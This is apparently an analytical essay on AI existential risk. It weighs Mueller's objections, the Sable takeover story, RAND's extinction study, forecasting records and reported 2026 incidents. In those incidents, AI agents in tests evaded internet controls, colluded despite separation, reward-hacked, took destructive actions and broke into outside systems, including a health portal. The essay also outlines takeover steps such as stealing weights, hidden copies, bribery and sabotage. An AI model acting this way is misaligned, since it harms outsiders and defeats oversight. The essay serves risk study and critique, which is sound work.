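One reply to Mueller is that a machine could get people to act for it. Heads of government get most physical work done by giving orders, paying salaries and persuading people, and a program could do all of this over a network. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, suggests in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI might steal money online and hire people for any physical work it needed. The AI might also manipulate the news and social media until few people wanted to resist.

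Software can also reach some equipment without human help. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. People had designed it, probably with the backing of two governments, but it did the damage using machinery that the plant's owners had installed.

Technicians already replace broken parts in Mueller's data centre, and power companies supply it with electricity, because somebody pays them. An AI that people found useful could keep this support without controlling any robots, and it could gain influence in the meantime.

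This help can stop, however, if workers ask questions, banks freeze accounts or police investigate. The most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful, since power also depends on law, loyalty, money and luck. A program could run thousands of copies of itself, an advantage no person has, but the copies would need computers that belong to somebody.

Mueller asks whether a machine could become omnipotent, which is more than an existential catastrophe would require. An arsonist can burn down a street without controlling the city. If a machine permanently took over every government, that could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

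Mueller's list of needs counts most heavily against sudden extinction, because a machine that relies on people for electricity and spare parts would destroy itself by killing them. The list counts much less against a machine that gains power slowly while people keep it running.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story

Mueller claims that all such scenarios ignore the question of implementation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a counterexample. Its middle section tells how a fictional AI called Sable kills everyone. The book came out in September 2025, three months before Mueller's article, perhaps too late for him to consider it.

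In the plot outlined by Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*, copies of Sable on different corporate networks begin to cooperate after its release. They steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), acquire computing power and set up a hidden central copy. Sable gains influence over millions of users and gathers power through scams, remote jobs, bribery, lobbying and criminal networks. It promotes robotics and automated biology to get access to laboratories, and it sabotages rival AI projects. In the end, it kills off humanity with a cancer engineered in a laboratory, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

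The story deals with most of what Mueller says is missing. Sable acts through people and robots, uses other people's computers, and removes its rivals. At first Sable cannot redesign itself without putting its goals at risk, so the story also does not begin with runaway self-improvement. Mueller is therefore wrong to say that all such scenarios ignore implementation.

His complaint is still partly right, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe each step without showing that it would work. Someone who offers a bribe may get what they want or go to prison, but in a story the writers decide which happens. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, a plan as long as Sable's could easily fail even if each step were fairly likely to work.

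The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Book Review* that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as just an example. It would therefore be unfair to reject their conclusion because this exact sequence is improbable. But one example can show at most that a takeover is possible. Their title makes a much stronger claim, that everyone dies if anyone builds such a machine. To support it, they would have to show that nearly every such machine would find some way to take over.

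The Spectator's reviewer calls the book's argument urgent but "not well developed". Asterisk's *More Was Possible* identifies two beliefs behind the book's proposal to monitor chips very strictly: that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that other systems cannot monitor or counter, and that such an AI could improve its own code so much that its amount of hardware would hardly matter. If several AIs had similar abilities, Sable would face opponents as capable as itself. If hardware does matter, as most of the economic research on self-improvement assumes, Sable would need a great deal of it, which somebody might notice.

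Other critics dismiss the whole subject. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the extinction thesis as mainly an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism and the concentration of computing power, and as a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble has amplified. Even if that is right about who benefits from talk of extinction, companies can profit from a true warning, so the criticism does not address whether any step of Sable's plan would work.

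### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied the physical steps more directly. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

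They counted only complete extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The team examined three routes: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world. An engineered pandemic was a plausible threat, but the AI would also have to kill the communities that isolated themselves. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but only if an AI could get industry to produce enormous quantities without international monitors finding out.

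According to the team, an AI could cause human extinction only if it had all four of these capabilities: adopting extinction as an objective, gaining control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuading people to help while hiding its purpose, and continuing to operate after society had collapsed. The last would be especially difficult because the AI would have to kill the survivors without the workers who had maintained its equipment.

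Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. He says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. Both can be true because the machine would have to pursue extinction deliberately, but its makers would not have to intend it. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and research on AI safety.

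The study supports Mueller's view that physical obstacles matter, but also shows that people can examine them in detail without dismissing the danger. It did not estimate a probability.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND had no reason to think an advanced AI would limit itself to three routes. It also argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next, including causing human extinction.

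The Dutch example is weaker than it looks. The bombing came after several days of fighting, when German troops were already in the country and German aircraft could attack other cities. It shows that an attacker with an army may not need to kill many people, but it does not explain how a program would get anything like an army. The objection is still right that a permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe. RAND did not study that because, as a commenter under the essay points out, it had deliberately limited its question to extinction.

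The Observatory also complains that RAND tried to predict what something far more intelligent than its researchers would do. This matters for the list of routes, since a superintelligence might find a fourth, but it doesn't affect the number of warheads or how many people would survive a disease.

### The AI agents that left their tests

Mueller also wrote that misbehaviour had not appeared in deployed systems. Several AI companies have since disclosed events that bear on this statement.

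In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The models also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Axios also reports that Meta has disclosed similar behaviour in its own tests.

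If "deployed" means released to customers with the usual safeguards, these events do not contradict Mueller. They happened during tests with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the instructions and software around ChatGPT can make such intrusions more than a hundred times less likely.

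Another case is harder to dismiss as a hacking test that went too far. In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed non-public data on an Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The Australian government later made the incident public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). A model's behaviour can harm organisations outside a laboratory whether or not the model is on sale.

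Mueller's explanation of misbehaviour has held up better than his reassurance about it. He had studied a boat-racing game in which an AI circled the course collecting points instead of winning the race. He put this down to a flaw in the reward system and saw no sign of independence. OpenAI uses a similar boat race to explain what happened in July. Its agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers. Most already had the correct answer, but they kept going because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it. One headline was *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), but the agents were still largely trying to pass the test. Anthropic likewise saw no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. Mueller could fairly call this a reward problem, but this kind of problem can also lead an AI to break into another company's computers.

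Mueller adds that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. They can do this only after they notice the problem. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but the company did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the company discovered it in July. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third at the time of its report.

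These events provide much less evidence about physical power. The agents entered computer systems, but neither company reports that they operated a robot, a factory or a laboratory, or recruited anyone to do so. They ran on electricity and hardware that other people paid for, and OpenAI was able to stop them. According to Anthropic, Claude did not copy itself out of its test environment. In one run, it tried several ways to get money for a phone number, all of which failed, and then found a free way to continue without one. Sable, by contrast, finds money and helpers without such trouble.

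The incidents also show that we cannot assume separate AI systems will keep each other in check. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they found ways to communicate, shared discoveries and divided up the work. But the agents were far from a single flawless planner. They got in each other's way, some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This counts against the belief that nothing can monitor or counter a capable AI, at least for today's models.

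OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which is fair, because the agents did things that nobody had told them to do and that affected outsiders. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks it might be the last warning shot we get. But a single incident gives little evidence about how much warning will come before a worse one.

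Mueller would leave control of AI to the laws and regulators of each field, such as copyright or medicine. A test inside an AI laboratory does not fit neatly into any of these. The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers what happened.

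People may also give AI agents control of physical devices, so that the agents would not have to seize it. Anthropic is previewing a technical standard that would let AI agents operate such devices safely, and the first users will be research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. If these connections become common, an agent that left its test environment could reach machines as well as data. The danger would then depend partly on which machines people had connected and whether they could still switch those machines off by hand.

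## How accurate have technology forecasts and AI scenarios been?

People have been predicting when intelligent machines will arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The target dates of some forecasts about weapons, clean energy and computer programs have passed too. Researchers can score these forecasts to test whether anyone predicts new technology well enough to be worth listening to.

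### Marking old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Many of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so they could not simply count successes. They looked for signs of expertise by checking whether experts agreed with each other and whether their dates differed from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. They reported that the experts contradicted each other considerably and that their dates were similar to those in both comparison groups. Experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

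Part of this result, the comparison between experts and non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The experts still contradicted one another, and many of them must have been badly wrong, since dates decades apart cannot all be right. But the database is a poor guide to what researchers in general believed, because, as MIRI, Sotala's employer at the time, later pointed out, people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions.

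Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases. In one, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work, which was far too optimistic. In another, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that the AI programs of his day would soon stall, and he was largely right about them.

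Military technology has a better record. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded forecasts that several authors had made in the 1990s about the year 2020, and judged their accuracy "respectably high", though they did so slightly before the target date. Weapons may also be easier to forecast than other technologies, since armies take decades to develop and buy them, and some of what they would own in 2020 was already in development when the forecasters wrote. Fye and colleagues (2013) looked at technology forecasts in general and found statistical evidence that long-term ones did worse than a random guess. It is hard to say who is right, because researchers use different methods to grade forecasts, a problem that Kott and Perconti raised.

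Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this literature for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that we can learn little from past exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and even for precise ones it may be difficult to find out what happened. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and often had no clear incentive to be accurate. In most cases nobody can compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser also complained that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, which can be chosen to support either side.

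The evidence about shorter forecasts is much better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, though there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. On AI alone, the annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is respectable and unusually honest, but the predictions carry no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate could come from good forecasts of surprising events or poor forecasts of obvious ones.

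### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to address several of Muehlhauser's objections at once. From June to October, 169 people gave probabilities for questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were experts in these or related fields. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the others as "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. All the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

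The organisers hoped that the experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, but they hardly did. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

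| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four events are treated as independent, the experts' forecasts gave the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. That ratio overstates the experts' advantage, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have missed all four. The four results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

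The experts did worse than the superforecasters on two climate technologies that progressed more slowly than either group expected. The experts expected plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the plants captured 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and these climate technologies, so their better AI forecasts may owe as much to general optimism about technology as to insight into AI.

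The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

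The organisers then compared each person's accuracy with their views on risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. With only 38 questions, the comparison could have missed a weak relation, but the results do not support claims that good forecasters have examined AI risk and either dismissed or confirmed it.

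More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### The expert panel on AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel (LEAP) that the institute has since set up to answer new questions about AI every month. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about science between August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

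A forecast that gave a 60% chance to something that then happened did not fail. But if the experts had spread that probability evenly over the years, they would have given the first year only about 4%.

The panel also expected slower progress than occurred on METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026, when the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

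In the same survey, the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI more strictly than is usual. The system had to outperform 90% of professionals at almost everything they do in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and more than half of the panel had to agree that it existed. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the two answers together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

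A few weeks later the panel considered catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities for one caused by AI:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
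| Rapid (matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 3% from the 2022 tournament, since killing a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction. The experts thought smaller disasters much more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70%.

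Whether an event counts towards a forecast can depend on the question's wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

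### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Unlike a survey question, which covers one quantity, a scenario has to get many things right at once. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. It has become the standard example of a scenario that came true.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of the technical claims in Kokotajlo's scenario held up. Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then to act as agents, alone or in groups. He expected revenue by 2023 to cover the cost of training runs above $100 million, and the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10^25 operations. He called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. Some advances came sooner than he expected. He predicted that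 AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

Nardo also finds that the political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Technical trends often follow fairly straight lines that forecasters can extend, though in 2021 it took some courage to do so and believe the result. Forecasters have no similar trend lines for how voters or governments will respond.

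Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the date might take Kokotajlo's 2021 post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he had a reason to be generous, but the technical record supports him. Selection is a separate concern, since many people wrote down their expectations for AI in those years, and this post became famous partly because it turned out well. If a hundred people guess, the best guess will look impressive even if nobody had any skill. Kokotajlo's post is better evidence of skill than a single lucky guess, because he got a long series of connected claims right, but his next scenario is a fairer test because people were watching before the results came in.

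### *AI 2027*

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, a company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and during 2027 it goes from automating all its programming to building superintelligence. In one of the two endings, people slow down and keep control, and in the other they race ahead and the AI wipes them out.

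Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to judge the scenario as a forecast. They also say that 2027 was only the most likely year for AGI, and that the dates by which they thought it 50% likely were somewhat later, which is possible because the probability trails off over many later years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. He accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, as the conjunction rule implies, but he thinks working through a specific future is useful even when that future is unlikely.

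Behind the story was a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One method started from METR's time horizons and extended the trend until AI could handle tasks long enough to qualify. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. At a steady pace, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would take 60 months. With the shrinking intervals, they take 39. Twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, take 53 months instead of 120. Any finite number of doublings takes less than 60 months, and at 60 months the horizon becomes infinite.

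titotal, the physicist who had investigated diamond nanorobots, attacked this model in a long critique in 2025. One of titotal's objections was that the accelerating curve largely determined the answer. The figures above show why. A modeller who misjudged the required horizon by a factor of a thousand would change the date by only 14 months, so the model gives an early date almost regardless of where AI starts or how good it has to become. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that a graph the group had shared did not match its own model.

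The group later acknowledged an error in the graph. It defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI able to do everything a person can would have no longest task, so its time horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. This is a reasonable argument that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply, and the date depends on both.

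The group replaced the model at the end of 2025, but the difficulty remained. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon would amount to fully automated programming, or whether any finite one would, and people still disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the method estimates how long that gain takes to double. After two doublings the gain would be 2, making programmers three times as fast. This is closer to what the forecast is about, but it relies on knowing the true speedup, which is notoriously hard to measure.

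### How the scenario has done so far

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the scenario's pace. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Progress on the time horizon was almost exactly on schedule when measured against one version of the old model, but at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the faulty graph.

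The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on track, though such predictions are easier to grade generously and the group was grading its own. It admitted that one long passage described what was already true at publication, and that the race between the leading companies was closer than in the story. AI also seemed to be speeding up research less than the scenario had said. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the writers attributed this mostly to their having lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up, which suggests that the gap reflects a mistaken starting point more than slow progress.

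If progress had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid climb to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group has moved its published expectations both earlier and later since the scenario appeared. The milestones differ slightly, so the table shows the direction of change better than its size.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
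| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| February 2026 | AI fully automates programming | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI replaces all human AI researchers | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Probably 2027, according to the whole team |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the April revision. The large change in November followed METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from that report that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. If they are right, the speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, they had judged the scenario to be running late.

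The group is right to revise its forecasts when it learns something, and it publishes each change with its reasons, but the revisions also show how unreliable the earlier dates were. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up this large by November a probability of under 4%. After the report, the group kept only the model runs that matched it, and the median date for replacing human AI researchers became February 2027. When they also required the runs to show a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. The model's new dates are doubtful because it had nearly ruled out what happened, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it had been wrong. They also used several simple extrapolations, which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All of these depend on the recent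 trend continuing, and the revision is based mostly on a single report whose estimate of AI's contribution other researchers dispute.

### The sceptics and mathematics

Forecasts that AI would stay weak have done worse than *AI 2027*. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who had been fairly sceptical, describes AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve almost none of the problems in a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though people wondered whether anyone had seriously tried those problems before. They then solved the Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence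 most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030.

Predictions have also differed on when AI will match the best human forecasters. In 2025 Nate Silver predicted that it would take 10 to 15 years. The economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote that year that language models still could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew this claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He had doubted that the models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but their results in mathematics changed his mind.

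Cowen was much closer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. However, four of the ten professionals did better than every individual AI system.

Forecasts have overestimated AI progress as well as underestimated it. On the software test that *AI 2027* got wrong, a survey of forecasters made a similar mistake, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts in a survey on 2025 were close on most benchmarks but 20 points too low on one test of hacking. Over a single year, people who extend existing trends have done reasonably well. The worst forecasts came from people who expected a trend to stop or thought some ability was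 beyond language models.

Toby Ord argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that the ability matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which methods work. This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot do useful research. It is less convincing about how fast that research would go, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new way of training large models takes a great many chips.

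Others accept that AI is progressing but doubt that it will lead to general superintelligence or an imminent intelligence explosion. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering work of training models within a few years, but does not think this will make the models dramatically different in nature. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, cites the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argued in September that no intelligence explosion is imminent.

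Two weeks after announcing his change of mind, Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for that, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by next year, and to fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed, which a sceptic in 2021 would have thought wildly optimistic.

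The outcome at the end of 2028 will not settle which of the two men is the better forecaster. Suppose someone now trusts them equally and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If no explosion has happened by then, this person should give Erdil about 62% of their trust, because Erdil gave that outcome a probability of 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. If an explosion has happened, they should give Kokotajlo about 71%.

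### From benchmark scores to extinction

Almost all the predictions that anyone has been able to check so far come from the early part of these scenarios. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is typical. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judges a number of the essays' near-term claims, but lists the intelligence explosion of 2027–29, and the superintelligence and decisive advantage of the 2030s, as pending.

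An early correct prediction supports a later claim only if people who reject the later claim would have expected something different. Suppose two forecasters both expect rapid progress in AI, but one thinks it has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe and the other says 1%. If the progress arrives, it doesn't show which of them to believe about catastrophe. Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on every benchmark for the next year and still disagree about whether future AI systems will treat people well, which they also discussed.

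The last step is also a different kind of question, because it depends on what goals AI systems will have, whether companies notice a problem in time, and how governments respond. Nardo's review of *What 2026 Looks Like* suggests that skill at forecasting capabilities does not carry over to politics, which Nardo thinks will increasingly shape how AI goes, along with the economy and culture. The same doubt applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that we still need to learn how their accuracy falls on other kinds, such as what would follow if some event happened. Most questions about existential risk are of that kind.

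Progress on the early steps of a scenario can still justify raising the probability of its outcome. In the expert panel's answers, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we ignore the cases in between, someone whose probability of rapid progress has risen from 25% to 75% because of recent results should raise their probability of catastrophe from 4% to 8%. The good record of those who predicted rapid progress justifies that increase. It doesn't show that 10% was the right figure for a world of rapid progress, because the panel could have said 1% or 50% and had the same record on benchmarks.

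A few people have given near-term dates for something close to the final step. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that within a year, unless companies slow down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. By November 2027 people should at least be able to see whether AI has come near that level, though they may find it hard to agree, because a system that could overthrow a government might not try. If no such system appears, Christiano will have lost very little credibility, since he thought that outcome twice as likely as the alternative.

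## What must a scenario show before it counts as a forecast?

Christiano's estimate has a probability and a date, so it meets the minimum definition of a forecast, but a probability and date chosen at random would meet it too. Readers also need a reason to believe the estimate, and there are few past cases to provide one for a technology that nobody has built. Philosophers of nanotechnology, climate scientists, oil company planners and nuclear engineers have all had the same difficulty, and some of their methods also work for existential risk.

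### Arguments from a mere possibility

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they don't. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adds "great uncertainty", where people may not even know their options, the possible consequences or which experts to trust. He puts most predictions about nanotechnology in this category, including the hopeful ones. He observes that enthusiasts and critics each notice how uncertain the other side's predictions are and play down the uncertainty of their own.

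People in such debates often rely on what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments. They argue that nobody should develop a technology because it could lead to something terrible, or that somebody should because it could lead to something wonderful. Such arguments can be good. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it might be loaded" is reason enough to stop, even if nobody has any grounds for thinking it is. But anyone can invent these arguments without limit, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war. People may then consider only the possibilities that someone happened to mention, or only those that suit them.

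Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is to check whether the technology could also do the opposite. Suppose someone argues that a technology should be stopped because it could cause a disaster. The argument fails if the technology could also bring a benefit that is at least as plausible as the disaster and at least as urgent to obtain as the disaster is to avoid. Hansson's example is insect-sized flying robots. Armies might use them to attack, but also to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely. A critic can answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute open, but each reply reveals an unstated assumption.

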